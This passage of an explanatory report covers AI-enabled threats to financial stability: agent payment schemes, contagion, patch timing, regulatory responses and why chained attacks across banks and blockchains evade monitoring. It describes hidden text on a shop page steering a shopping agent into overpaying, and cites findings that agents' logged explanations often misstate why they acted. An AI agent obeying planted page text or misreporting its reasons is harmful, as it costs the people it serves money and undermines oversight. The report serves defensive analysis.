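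2. The agent compares shoes on several websites. One shop's page contains hidden text that makes the agent prefer a $119 pair, which other shops sell for $79.
3. The shop signs a cart that lists the exact item and price. A customer who was present would review the cart and sign it too. Here the agent can accept it because it fits the intent mandate.
4. A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present. The bank can approve the payment, refuse it or ask the customer to confirm.

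The signatures prove that the customer set the limit, that the shop offered this cart and that nobody changed either record afterwards, but not that the agent chose well. The hidden text influenced the agent before the shop created the cart, so the $119 pair passes every check. This customer overpays by $40. If the page has the same effect on 50,000 agents, their owners overpay by $2 million, although no payment exceeds its limit.

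Coinbase introduced another scheme, x402, in May 2025. It suits small payments between machines, such as a fee for one data request. A server replies to the request with a price and a receiving address, and the agent's wallet signs a payment, typically in a stablecoin. The server or a payment service checks the signature and amount before completing the transfer on a blockchain. The transfer usually cannot be reversed. The basic scheme does not require a signed record of what the customer wanted, so the wallet or the agent's software must enforce any spending limit.

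Visa and Mastercard announced schemes for agent payments in April 2025. These replace the card number with a token that the network can tie to a particular agent and to the customer's limits. Customers have some protection if an agent is hijacked, because they can still dispute a card payment. But a dispute may be harder to win if the customer authorised the agent and the goods arrived as described.

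Ren and colleagues tested a design that takes authorisation away from the language model. The agent can only propose an action in a fixed format. Separate software with fixed rules checks the agent's identity, mandate and approvals, then issues a one-time token for that exact trade. An agent without this protection accepted all 36 attempts at an unauthorised action. An agent with the rules in its prompt accepted 20, and the separated design accepted none.

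The separated design also let through all eight legitimate actions. Eight is too few to show how often it would block honest customers, since a system that wrongly blocked one in four legitimate actions would still let all eight through about 10% of the time. Its designers present the results only as a demonstration of the mechanism. The design would not have protected the shoe buyer, because that agent stayed within its mandate.

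### Who intended the loss?

Market-manipulation law often requires proof of intent. In the United States, prosecutors may have to show that a trader meant to create a false price, although recklessness is enough for some civil charges. The owner of an agent that learned to push up a token's price may have intended only to profit. EU law defines manipulation partly by its effects, such as an abnormal price, so regulators can act without proving intent. The most serious criminal cases still require it. Competition law has a similar gap because, as Dou and colleagues note, enforcers look for communication or shared intent.

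A case against a human trader shows how hard such prosecutions can be. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts on Mango Markets, a DeFi exchange, to take both sides of a large bet on its token, MNGO. He then bought MNGO on the markets that supplied Mango's price oracle, and the price rose more than tenfold. One of his accounts now showed a paper profit, and he borrowed about $110 million of other assets against it. He publicly defended his actions as "legal open market actions, using the protocol as designed". He returned about $67 million under a deal with Mango's token holders.

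A New York jury convicted Eisenberg in April 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 the trial judge overturned all three verdicts. He set aside the two commodities convictions because Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico and prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong district. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because prosecutors had not proved that he made a false statement. Mango's software lent automatically to anyone with enough collateral, and it had no terms of service that forbade what he did.

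The ruling did not establish that "the code allowed it" is a defence to market manipulation. On the commodities charges, the judge decided only that the case was brought in the wrong district, which does not normally prevent a new trial elsewhere. The wire fraud acquittal is more useful to future defendants, because prosecutors may struggle to find a false statement if a contract lends without requiring the borrower to make any. The owner of an AI agent could also argue that no person intended the trade. Eisenberg, who planned his trades, could hardly have argued this. The agent's logged reasoning might not settle the matter, because Ren and colleagues found that such explanations often misstate why an agent acted.

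Supervisors can avoid part of this problem by holding firms responsible for their software regardless of intent. Ren and colleagues report that ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, holds an investment firm fully responsible even for algorithms it gets from others. In the United States, the model risk guidance that took effect in April 2026 does not cover AI agents. Neither approach applies to a private individual who runs a DeFi trading agent from a home computer.

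## How could separate losses become a crisis of the financial system?

A theft becomes a crisis when it keeps other firms from paying what they owe, or makes customers doubt that those firms can pay. No cyberattack has yet set off such a crisis, so most of what is known about the danger comes from scenarios, economic theory and a few smaller incidents.

### How a loss spreads

Suppose a bank has €10 billion in cash, €30 billion in government bonds and €60 billion in loans. Depositors supplied €92 billion of this and shareholders €8 billion. Thieves take €100 million, which the bank can easily bear. But it shuts down its payment systems for two days to get the intruders out, and when it reopens, worried customers withdraw €25 billion.

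The bank still owns more than it owes, but it is short of cash (a liquidity shortage). It pays out its €10 billion and must quickly sell bonds to raise another €15 billion. If these sales push the price down by 5%, the bank's bonds lose about €1.5 billion in value, fifteen times what the thieves took. A second bank with an equal holding of the same bonds loses the same amount, although nobody attacked it. If its depositors start to worry too, it may also have to sell bonds.

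The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) describes how extreme losses from a cyber incident could similarly cause funding strains, raise doubts about solvency and disrupt wider markets. The main risk it identifies is that many firms could fail together because they use the same software, cloud services and payment networks.

Shared suppliers make simultaneous failures much more likely. Suppose each of 20 banks has a 1% chance of being out of action on any given day. If their failures are independent, the chance that five or more are out at once is about one in 730,000. If the banks instead fail only when a shared supplier does, and that supplier has a 1% chance of failing each day, all 20 are out on about one day in a hundred. The average number of banks out is the same in both cases, but customers and other banks can work around one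 closed bank much more easily than 20.

A failure of this kind occurred in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. The ESRB cites estimates that it cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion. This was an accident, and firms could start repairs as soon as they knew the cause, but an attacker might keep changing the method while they worked. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) worry less about new types of attack than about AI spreading familiar ones through shared technology.

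Payment and settlement systems are even harder to replace. A firm can move to another cloud provider over several months, but it cannot send today's margin payment through a different clearing house. If it misses the payment, the clearing house may declare it in default and sell its positions, which can push prices down further.

In November 2023, a ransomware attack hit the New York brokerage of ICBC, China's largest bank, and disrupted the settlement of its trades in US government bonds. The brokerage temporarily owed $9 billion to BNY Mellon, the bank that settled its trades, and its parent had to supply more capital. The bond market kept working, but a broker without a wealthy parent might have failed, even though the attackers had not stolen the $9 billion.

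### Less time to install patches

A cyberattack can spread to many firms only while they all have the same unfixed flaw. The ESRB argues that several delays used to give defenders time to fix it. A researcher who found a serious flaw would usually tell the software's maker privately and wait up to 90 days before publishing. After publication, attackers still needed time to turn the description into a working exploit and adapt it to a particular organisation.

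AI agents can shorten these later steps, partly because a patch helps them locate the flaw it fixes. According to the ESRB, current models can reportedly turn a known flaw into a usable attack in much less than a day. The time between the first attack and widespread automated attacks could fall from weeks to hours.

Suppose a bank takes ten days to test and install a patch. If attackers need three weeks to write an exploit, the bank finishes 11 days ahead of them. If they need only one day, the bank is exposed for nine days. If a new critical patch then came out every week, the bank would always have at least one unpatched flaw that attackers could exploit.

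The bank could install patches without testing them, but it would risk an outage like the one CrowdStrike's update caused for its customers. It also has to assess each flaw before deciding what to fix first. A team that receives 20 critical flaws a day and can assess only 15 will be 150 behind after a month, and it won't have looked at any medium-rated ones. The minor flaws described earlier therefore stay open long enough for attackers to chain them.

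The ESRB calls this a collapse of time buffers. It expects attackers to have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term, but thinks defenders will probably gain more in the long run. It had limited data on real attacks at the time and relied mostly on what the models had done in tests. The thefts in India since then don't show whether its assessment is right, because no published account links any loss to an exploit that attackers derived from a new patch.

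### Three scenarios from the ESRB

The ESRB's paper ends with three hypothetical scenarios, to which it assigns no probability.

| Scenario | Attackers and targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of trust | Criminals rob small banks, other financial firms and crypto firms | Some firms fail, but the financial system keeps working |
| Long-term spying | States with strong cyber capabilities enter large banks and financial authorities | Secrets leak and EU firms lose business, but services continue |
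| Coordinated disruption | A state attacks payment, clearing and settlement systems | Severe damage to the whole EU financial sector |

The first scenario is closest to the thefts of autumn 2026. Most banks suffer only minor losses, but authorities have to take over one and wind it down or restructure it, and several crypto firms go bankrupt. Customers of small banks move their money to larger ones because they fear an attack on their own bank. Rating agencies then downgrade the smaller banks, which makes their borrowing more expensive and drives away more money. A small bank could therefore lose deposits without having been attacked.

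In the second scenario, intruders get into the systems of most large banks within three months and stay there. The banks notice odd behaviour but attribute it to noise. Money keeps moving, and the harm comes slowly as foreign competitors learn the banks' plans.

The ESRB's third scenario, its only systemic one, combines attacks on infrastructure with a disinformation campaign. The attackers also leak their AI model so that criminals and activists can join in. They want the system to stop, whereas thieves generally need payments to keep working until they have moved the money. A thief could still cause wider damage by accident.

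All three scenarios assume that EU institutions lack access to comparable AI models. This looks less likely now that GPT-6 Astra is on general sale, although its safeguards may also block some defensive work. The disinformation campaign does not depend on this assumption, since a false report that a bank cannot pay may start withdrawals even if nobody has broken into it.

### When traders choose between staying and running

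Whether withdrawals turn into a crisis depends on what each trader expects the others to do. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model this as a game between traders, some human and some AI. After a shock, each trader either stays (keeps a position) or runs (sells or withdraws money). A crisis occurs if the share of money that leaves is greater than θ (theta), the share the system can lose, so a higher θ means a stronger system.

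Staying costs an amount c, such as the cost of financing the position, and brings in b if there is no crisis. Running brings in nothing and costs nothing. If c is 4 and b is 10, the payoffs are:

| Choice | No crisis | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 − 4 = 6 | −4 |
| Run | 0 | 0 |

A trader who puts the chance of avoiding a crisis at q expects to gain 10q − 4 by staying, so staying is worthwhile if q is above 40%.

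Nobody knows θ exactly. Each trader has a private estimate of it and runs if that estimate is too low. A trader at the borderline cannot tell how many others have lower estimates, so they treat every share of runners, from none to all, as equally likely. If everyone who runs gets their money out, this trader puts the chance that no more than 40% run at 40%, which is the break-even chance. The tipping point, θ*, is then 40%. A system that can lose more than that survives, and a weaker one collapses. In general, θ* = c / b.

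Danielsson and Uthemann represent speed by the chance of getting out in time. Humans who run succeed with probability p, while AI traders always succeed. If μ is the share of traders that are AI, the tipping point becomes:

θ* = (c / b) · [(1 − μ) · p + μ]

The part in square brackets is the share of money that would leave if everyone tried to run. Suppose humans get out half the time. With only human traders, the tipping point is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. If half the traders are AI, it is 0.4 × 0.75 = 30%. A system that can lose 25% of its money survives in the first case and fails in the second.

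A theft could push a system past this point. If half the traders are AI and a theft cuts the system's strength, θ, from 31% to 29%, the system moves from just above the tipping point to just below it. This small drop changes the traders' best response from staying to running.

More accurate information makes the change at the tipping point more abrupt, but doesn't move the tipping point itself. When estimates are rough, some traders leave a sound system early and others stay in a failing one, so the outflow builds up gradually. When estimates are very accurate, nearly everyone stays if the system is just above the tipping point and leaves if it is just below.

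If all traders rely mostly on the same public signal, there may be no single tipping point. Everyone staying and everyone running may both be stable outcomes, because each trader expects the rest to read the signal the same way. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI traders are especially prone to this, since they often use similar designs and buy data from the same few vendors. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) similarly expects future flash crashes to come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting to the same information at once.

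The model shows why faster exits can make a system more fragile, but it does not include how long a crisis takes. Danielsson and Uthemann's prediction that crises could unfold in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks is plausible but does not follow from the equations. The model also assumes that AI traders always get out, which is hard to believe when nearly all traders are AI, because being fast helps only if somebody else is slower. The formula is therefore most useful for a market where only a minority of traders are fast. Nobody has measured its values for a real market, so it cannot be used to estimate how close any market is to a crisis.

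Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI traders to absorb small shocks but make large ones worse. If they are right, several quiet years would be poor evidence that AI had made markets safer. They also warn that AI performs best where past data are plentiful, while each crisis differs from earlier ones. Firms could come to trust these systems in quiet times and then depend on them in a crisis, when the systems are least reliable.

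### What central banks could do in a fast crisis

A central bank can stop a run by lending cash to sound firms so that they don't have to sell assets at whatever price they can get. Officials usually decide case by case, which may be too slow if AI traders leave the market within minutes. Danielsson and Uthemann propose lending that starts automatically under preset conditions. If traders know that the central bank will lend once prices fall 10%, a strategy that pays only after a 20% fall loses its appeal.

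Such a rule could be risky if it relied on a price that someone could manipulate. An attacker might push the price down to trigger the lending, much as the trader in the DeFi example pushed up the price of ETH to borrow. Firms might also take more risk if they expected a rescue. After a cyberattack, the central bank also may not know which firms' records are correct. Lending against assets that a firm no longer owns would put public money at risk.

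Danielsson and Uthemann also want authorities to have their own AI systems, linked directly to those of private firms. A central bank could then query each firm's system about how it would respond to a planned measure, combine the responses, and repeat the process. The Bank of England has already run a slower exercise of this kind with people. The responses would be useful only if the firms' systems later behaved as predicted, and a firm may have reason to make its system appear less reactive than it is. The links would also connect many institutions to one central point, which would need strong protection.

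A simpler proposal is a register in which firms list the AI systems they use for critical work. A supervisor could then see that, say, 15 of 20 large funds relied on the same model, though the register would not stop a run.

### Why losses may stay contained

Banks hold capital to absorb losses, and the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026) calls the euro area's banks financially sound, with robust capital and liquidity. The €100 million theft in the earlier example would use up little of such a bank's capital. But capital cannot restart a failed payment system, and customers who cannot reach their money may try to withdraw it as soon as they can, even if the bank is well capitalised.

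Specialised software also gives some protection. The IMF noted in May that closed programs written for the financial industry are harder to attack than open-source software, whose code anyone can read, but it expected this advantage to erode quickly. The advantage was never complete, because specialised programs often run on ordinary operating systems, and the IMF says Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in every major one. The IMF was also reassured that models this capable were not yet widely available, but that remained true for only a few months.

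Banks can sometimes delay a payment or recover the money, as Spandana tried to do, whereas a transfer on a public blockchain usually cannot be reversed. These measures help most with a single theft. In a larger incident, delays can harm the payees. If a bank holds back €5 billion while it checks for fraud, the firms waiting for that money may miss payments of their own. Reversing completed payments would cause more trouble, because the recipients may already have passed the money on. Large payment systems treat settled payments as final for this reason, so reversal is not a general remedy for a crisis.

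The best evidence against alarm is that most cyber incidents in finance have stayed within one institution. Even the ICBC attack did not stop the bond market. The ESRB argues that this record depended on attacks being expensive, rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping.

Overlapping outages would increase much faster than attacks. Suppose each successful attack puts a bank out of action for three days, and attacks fall on random dates. With two attacks a year, two outages would overlap about once in 60 years. With twenty a year, it would happen about three times a year. Ten times as many attacks would produce nearly 200 times as many overlaps. Most of these would involve only two banks and do little wider harm, but because overlaps rise so steeply, a long calm record is a weaker guide to a period in which attacks are much cheaper.

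### Stablecoins and tokenised assets

Crypto losses have mostly stayed within crypto. Four weeks after the Binance theft, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the UK financial system as resilient, with limited spillovers between markets. This was a general judgement, not an assessment of the theft, but the Bank would probably have noticed a serious shock to UK banks.

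Trouble at a crypto firm has spread to a bank before, though. After the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, crypto firms withdrew about $8 billion from Silvergate, a Californian bank that specialised in serving them. Silvergate sold bonds at a loss of more than $700 million to cover the withdrawals, and in March 2023 it announced that it would close. FTX collapsed because of fraud, not a cyberattack, but a large enough theft from an exchange could start the same sequence.

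Days later, losses spread in the other direction, from a bank to crypto. The issuer of USDC, a large stablecoin, disclosed that $3.3 billion of its reserves were at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. USDC fell below 90 cents and recovered after US authorities guaranteed the bank's deposits, so public support for the bank also rescued USDC holders.

A run on a stablecoin could put pressure on banks in the same way as the run on Silvergate. Suppose an issuer has $100 billion of tokens in circulation, backed by $10 billion in bank deposits and $90 billion in short-term US government debt. A theft makes holders doubt the token, and they redeem $20 billion in one day. To pay them, the issuer withdraws all its deposits and sells $10 billion of the debt. The market for US government debt is large enough to absorb such a sale on most days. But if the issuer kept all its deposits at one bank,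 and that bank held $40 billion in deposits overall, the bank would lose a quarter of them overnight.

The danger depends more on where issuers and exchanges keep their cash than on the size of the crypto market. An issuer is much less of a threat to any one bank if it spreads its deposits over twenty.

Tokenised assets, which are blockchain tokens that represent ordinary assets such as bonds or fund shares, create another link. If a bank accepts them as collateral and a flaw in the smart contract lets someone create false ones, a loan the bank thought was safe may be unsecured. The bank would then demand other collateral, and the borrower might have to sell ordinary bonds to provide it. Many issuers of such tokens can freeze or replace them, which makes theft easier to undo than with most cryptocurrencies. The ESRB's first scenario includes tokenisation firms among the targets, but the wider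 financial system still keeps operating.

### What authorities have asked firms to do

In May 2026 the UK Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued a joint statement on advanced AI models. In the text published by the FCA, they ask boards to understand the risk and take account of old, unsupported systems. They also ask firms to fix more flaws and fix them faster, keep track of outside software, consider automated defences and be able to restore services quickly. The statement is not meant to set new expectations, so its practical effect depends on how supervisors use the existing rules.

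In July the ECB went further and wrote to the chief executives of the roughly 110 large banks it supervises directly, giving them until 31 October to submit action plans with specific measures, resources, responsibilities and dates (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The deadline applied only to the plans, so the repairs could come later. The letter also covers the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, according to Pape's *ECB tells banks* (2026). A&O Shearman's *ECB calls significant institutions to draft an action plan* (2026) adds that the ECB holds each bank's management primarily responsible and treats the threat as a long-term change.

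Claudia Buch, the ECB's chief bank supervisor, said on 7 December that the ECB was reviewing significant banks' action plans on cyber threats and would share its findings and good practices (Data Governance Signal, *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*). The ECB's latest annual review found weaknesses in cyber security and other technology at 92% of lenders, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*).

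An individual bank's plans can do little about flaws in shared products. A bank that uses a closed-source program has to wait for the program's maker to write the patch. The ESRB therefore wants software companies, AI companies, banks and authorities to coordinate their responses. In December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for authorities to act on poor patching by big technology companies and to develop "quick and dirty" answers.

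International commitments are less specific so far. Adrian says work by the G7, seven large advanced economies, treats AI-enabled threats as shared weaknesses that need a coordinated response, but gives no measure or deadline. The ECB (2026) mentions its own work on this in the G7 and other international bodies. In August the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20, called cyber risk from advanced AI the "most immediate concern". He urged financial firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once, according to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*.

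The UK has begun to rehearse for such events. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that an industry group simulated the failure of a global cloud provider in October. It also says that authorities planned a December exercise to coordinate their response to several AI-related incidents at once. In 2027 the Bank of England will add an advanced AI scenario to its stress test of how firms cope with disruption and restore their services.

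## Why are chained attacks hard to see while they are under way?

Binance received an alert because large sums were leaving its own wallets. A chain that runs through several firms may not produce such a clear signal at any of them. Seven features of financial markets help to hide these chains. Most of these features also make legitimate payments and trades faster or more private, so removing them would also disadvantage legitimate users.

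### Each institution sees only part of the chain

Suppose thieves take over the payout system of an online marketplace that pays its sellers through 20 banks and payment firms. They send out $2 million as 400 payments of $5,000, spread evenly across the 20 institutions. Each institution sees 20 payments totalling $100,000, about what a small employer might pay out on payday. An alert set at $250,000 per customer per day would not go off at any of them, though it would have if all the money had left through one bank.

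The marketplace could find all 400 payments in its own records if somebody compared them with actual sales. A payment system's operator sees every payment on its network, but not cash or crypto, and it usually knows less than the banks about who owns the accounts. Anyone can read Ethereum's ledger, but it doesn't show what happens on other blockchains or inside an exchange.

BIS's *Project Hertha*, run with the Bank of England, tested whether a payment system's wider view helps banks detect money laundering, using simulated data covering 1.8 million accounts. Banks working alone identified 44% of the accounts involved in laundering, and 49% when they also used the payment system's findings. The findings helped particularly with schemes spread over many institutions, but the banks still missed about half of the laundering accounts.

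The records are divided because many separate institutions keep them. This protects customers, because an intruder or a curious employee at one bank can't read everyone's payments. A single database of all payments would remove that protection and become a very attractive target.

### Each step can be legitimate

Most automatic checks test whether somebody has permission to do something, such as whether the password is right, the firm has approved the payee or the trader may hold the position. An attacker with valid credentials can pass all of these, and in the altered-record thefts that CERT-In described, the payments themselves followed normal procedures.

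Permitted trades can also combine into something harmful. In September 2026 India's markets regulator, SEBI, took action against two related firms over trades in smaller, less liquid stocks. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) reports that the firms allegedly used futures trades to distort prices and profited through options. Futures and options are contracts whose value depends on the price of a stock. A trader can lose a little on futures while moving the price, and gain more on options. Someone who checked only the futures would see a trader making small losses, which is legal.

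Firms use standing permissions so that staff and software can work without asking for approval each time. A company that made 2,000 payments a day and spent five minutes rechecking each one would need about 21 full-time employees to do it. It could recheck only the riskiest payments, but these would rarely include a payment of a normal amount to an approved supplier.

### Money can move faster than the checks

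In the marketplace example, each institution handles 20 payments. If the thieves used instant payments and spaced them ten seconds apart at each institution, they would take the whole $2 million in less than four minutes. Many firms check their payments against their own books, a process called reconciliation, only hourly or daily. A firm that checks hourly would find the theft about half an hour later on average, and one that checks daily might not find it until the next morning.

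All the steps in an atomic transaction take effect together, so nobody can notice the flash loan and then block the trade that follows. Defenders therefore have to look for earlier signs. Attackers often place their own smart contract on the blockchain before they use it, and anyone can examine its code in the meantime. Zhou and colleagues found a gap between placement and use in 103 (56%) of the attacks they studied. In the category with the shortest gaps, the average was about an hour.

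*BACKRUNNER* (Shou, Ke and colleagues, 2024) examined 54 attacks from January 2023 to May 2024 that each caused a loss of at least $100,000. In 50 of them, the attacker's contract was in place at least one second before the attack. The contract can give defenders a warning, but only software can act on one second's notice, and the contract may not reveal the whole plan. In a theft from the DeFi lender Onyx Protocol, for example, the attacker supplied some essential values, including the size of the flash loan, only when starting the attack.

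Some attacks give no such warning. *LookAhead* (2024) notes that some need no new contract, and that a small share happen while the contract is being created. In other cases, attackers habitually leave a gap between creating the contract and using it, though blockchains do not require one. Zhou and colleagues suggested that attackers left this gap because defenders had no tool that could use it in time. If so, better tools could lead attackers to shorten it.

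Both systems are fast by design. Instant payments let a shop or a worker use money at once. Atomic transactions keep an honest trader from getting stuck halfway through a trade, and flash loans would not work without them. A compulsory delay would give defenders more time, but it would also make every honest payee wait.

### Private routes remove the public waiting period

An Ethereum transaction normally waits in a public queue, the mempool, until somebody adds it to a block. If a defender's program recognises an attack in the queue, it can sometimes get its own transaction in first and move the endangered money to safety. But an attacker can instead send the transaction privately to the firms that assemble blocks, so that the public sees it only after it has taken effect.

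Honest traders use private routes to avoid sandwich attacks. In a sandwich attack, the attacker sees a large purchase waiting in the queue, buys the same asset first, and sells it after the large purchase has pushed the price up. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of Ethereum and other blockchains increasingly rely on private routes and similar protections.

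Thieves have moved to private routes too. *Demystifying Private Transactions and Their Impact in PoW and PoS Ethereum* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found private transactions in 10.6% of DeFi attacks between June 2021 and September 2022, and in 41.2% from then to the end of 2023. Shou and colleagues found that only 17 of 158 attack transactions were publicly visible before they took effect. The two results are hard to compare because Shou and colleagues counted transactions instead of attacks and included a second blockchain. Still, both studies suggest that a defender who watches only the public queue will miss many attacks.

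Private routing has also become a weaker warning sign. In Lyu and colleagues' later period, private transactions made up about 6% of all Ethereum transactions but appeared in 41% of attacks, so they were roughly seven times as common in attacks. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) reports that half of all Ethereum transactions were private by February 2025. At that level, even if every attack used a private route, private routes would be only twice as common in attacks as in transactions overall.

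When attackers use these routes, tools that watch the queue cannot see the attack, but other tools can still examine new contracts and finished blocks. The warning in *On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation* (2025) that traditional monitoring loses all visibility therefore applies only to the first kind of tool.

Closing the private routes would expose honest traders to more sandwich attacks, and it might not save much stolen money. Shou and colleagues tested this by publicly attacking their own contract, which held $3,000. At least six bots competed to take the money first, making 189 bids in less than 600 milliseconds. After fees, less than $500 was left, so a real victim would have got little back even if an honest rescuer had run the winning bot.

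Private routes don't hide transactions from every attacker, either. Over three years, Heimbach and colleagues identified 30,607 sandwich attacks on private Ethereum transactions. On Solana, a blockchain without a public queue, they identified 28 million, which earned the attackers about $345 million after fees. Some of the computers that process Solana's transactions and some of the applications that submit them appear to have exposed users' trades. So a system can hide pending transactions from public-spirited defenders while some attackers still see them.

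### Addresses do not show who owns them

A bank normally knows its customer's name, but a public blockchain shows only an address, and one person can create thousands of them. A new address has no history, so a defender cannot easily tell a thief from a new user. In some of the Solana attacks, one wallet made the first trade and another made the last. Heimbach and colleagues could connect the two wallets because tokens had moved between them.

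Bridges add another difficulty because each blockchain has its own ledger. To follow money across a bridge, an investigator has to match a deposit on one ledger with a payout on the other. If 30 people each moved about $50,000 across the same bridge within ten minutes, the amounts and times alone would leave 30 possible matches for each payout. Many bridges publish an identifier that links the deposit to the payout, but someone still has to look it up, and the thief may move the money again in the meantime.

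Pseudonymity often delays identification without preventing it, since the ledger keeps a permanent record. The FBI attributed the Binance theft to a particular group, but this did not recover the money that had already moved. The Atlantic Council's *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems* quotes a warning that attribution becomes "significantly harder" when many agents can adapt and hide their origins. This is plausible, but the article doesn't document a theft in which agents did this.

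Pseudonymity is a deliberate feature of public blockchains, and it protects people from their neighbours as well as from the authorities. If every address carried a name, anyone could look up what its owner earned, saved and spent. Identity checks at crypto exchanges are a compromise. The exchange learns its customers' names without publishing them, but the checks do not cover people who never use an exchange.

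### Honest software behaves in similar ways

An attacker's program might trade large amounts in several places within seconds and keep the profit, as many legitimate trading programs do. In arbitrage, for example, a program buys an asset where it is cheap and sells it where it is more expensive. *The Evolution of Maximal Extractable Value* (2026) cites a study that found $132 billion of one type of arbitrage on Ethereum's decentralised exchanges between September 2022 and October 2023, nearly 30% of their trading volume.

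Researchers often separate honest programs from attackers by looking at many trades. Heimbach and colleagues counted a bot as a sandwich attacker only if it had made at least 100 apparent attacks, most of them profitable, and these made up at least a quarter of its swaps. This avoids accusing a busy trader whose orders sometimes fall on both sides of somebody else's by chance. But a thief who empties a lender once would not produce enough trades for such a test.

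Another approach is to exclude known honest traders. The detector in *Protecting DeFi Platforms against Non-Price Flash Loan Attacks* (2025) uses a list of addresses whose past activity suggests they are harmless. The list reduces mistakes about established bots but doesn't help with new ones.

Attacks that manipulate a price evidently differ from harmless transactions in ways a detector can find. *Detecting Various DeFi Price Manipulations with LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a detector that uses a language model to work out how a transaction affects prices. It raised no false alarms on 96,800 harmless transactions and took an average of 2.5 seconds for each one. However, that is too slow to stop an atomic transaction that has already begun, and a detector that analyzes a single transaction cannot assess a chain that starts with a bank payment.

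In securities markets, even a long investigation may not settle whether trading was honest. SEBI barred the New York trading firm Jane Street from India's securities market in July 2025. It alleged that the firm had pushed up an index of bank shares by buying the shares and related futures, while holding larger options positions that would gain when the index fell again. Jane Street called its trading ordinary index arbitrage and was still denying manipulation before a tribunal in October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026).

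A month earlier, Jane Street had argued that surveillance reports by SEBI and the National Stock Exchange found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). SEBI replied that the firm had enough documents and should explain its trades (Business Standard, 2026, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*). A tribunal needs stronger proof than a monitoring team needs to raise an alert. But if the two sides still disagree about the same trades after more than a year, software is unlikely to classify such cases reliably in seconds.

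Chained attacks resemble honest trading because open markets let attackers and honest traders use the same functions. Restricting arbitrage would make unusual trading stand out more, but it would also leave wrong prices uncorrected for longer, so attackers could exploit them more easily.

### Laws and rivalry limit what firms share

The 20 institutions in the marketplace example could have discovered the theft by comparing their records. But privacy and bank secrecy laws restrict such comparisons, and a bank may also break the law if it lets a customer find out that it suspects them. Trading firms have another reason for secrecy, because a rival who saw their orders could copy their strategies.

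Institutions store data in different formats and define types of crime differently, which BIS's *Project Aurora* (2023) identifies as an obstacle. One bank may record a payee's full legal name and another an abbreviation, so a computer may not recognise that both names refer to the same firm.

Sharing warnings may also cost a firm more than it gains. Suppose each of 20 banks could spend $1 million a year sending warnings that save every other bank $100,000. A bank that did this alone would save the other 19 a total of $1.9 million but lose $1 million itself. If all 20 took part, each would spend $1 million and save $1.9 million. This is why Aldasoro and colleagues call for better reciprocity as well as faster sharing and stronger legal protection.

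Nobody benefits much from incompatible formats, and adopting common ones would mainly take money and staff time. But lawmakers chose the privacy rules deliberately, and weakening them could harm innocent people, because banks sometimes drop customers who seem too risky to be worth the cost of checking. If all 20 banks acted on the same mistaken warning about a customer, that person might be unable to open an account anywhere.

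### How blockchains, banks and securities markets compare

| Setting | What others can see | How long a step can usually be stopped or undone |
|---|---|---|
| Public blockchain | Anyone can see completed steps, but not the owners' names | Hardly at all once a step is final |
| Bank payments | Each bank sees its own customers, and the payment system sees its own network | Seconds for an instant payment, hours or days for some others |
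| Securities markets | Each exchange sees its own trades, and regulators can combine records later | Often until settlement, usually one business day after the trade in the United States |

Securities markets keep the fullest records. The US Consolidated Audit Trail follows orders for stocks and options across brokers and exchanges and links them to customers. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, designed it to give regulators timely access to comprehensive trading data. But firms generally report by the following morning, so the trail is more useful for reconstructing an attack than for stopping one. It also doesn't include bank payments or most crypto trading. Exchanges monitor trading in real time, but each sees only its own market.

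The SEC is scaling back the consolidated audit trail to save money. In March 2026 it approved storing the data for less time and doing less processing and reporting, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). Katten's *Declawing the CAT* describes separate changes to how the trail links the stages of an order. Shorter storage should make little difference to an attack in progress, but with weaker links it could take longer to trace an order from one firm to another.

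Larger changes may follow. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) opened a full review in April. In August, SEC chair Paul Atkins said the agency would restructure the trail and rescind the 2012 rule that created it (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*).

A chain that crosses these settings can exploit the weakness of each. When stolen money leaves a bank, the bank may still be able to delay it, but the payment looks ordinary. Once the money is on a public blockchain, its movements are visible to everyone, but almost nobody can bring it back. A crypto exchange in between is often in the best position to act, but it may not know the deposit was stolen unless the bank tells it in time.

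Defenders often have the most time to notice an attack before any money moves. The Binance attackers controlled two developers' systems for nine days before the theft, and even the fastest AI agent needed more than five hours to take over AISI's test network. During that time, most of the evidence is in one firm's own systems, which the firm can search without asking a competitor for data or working out who owns an address.

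## What monitoring could catch them in time?

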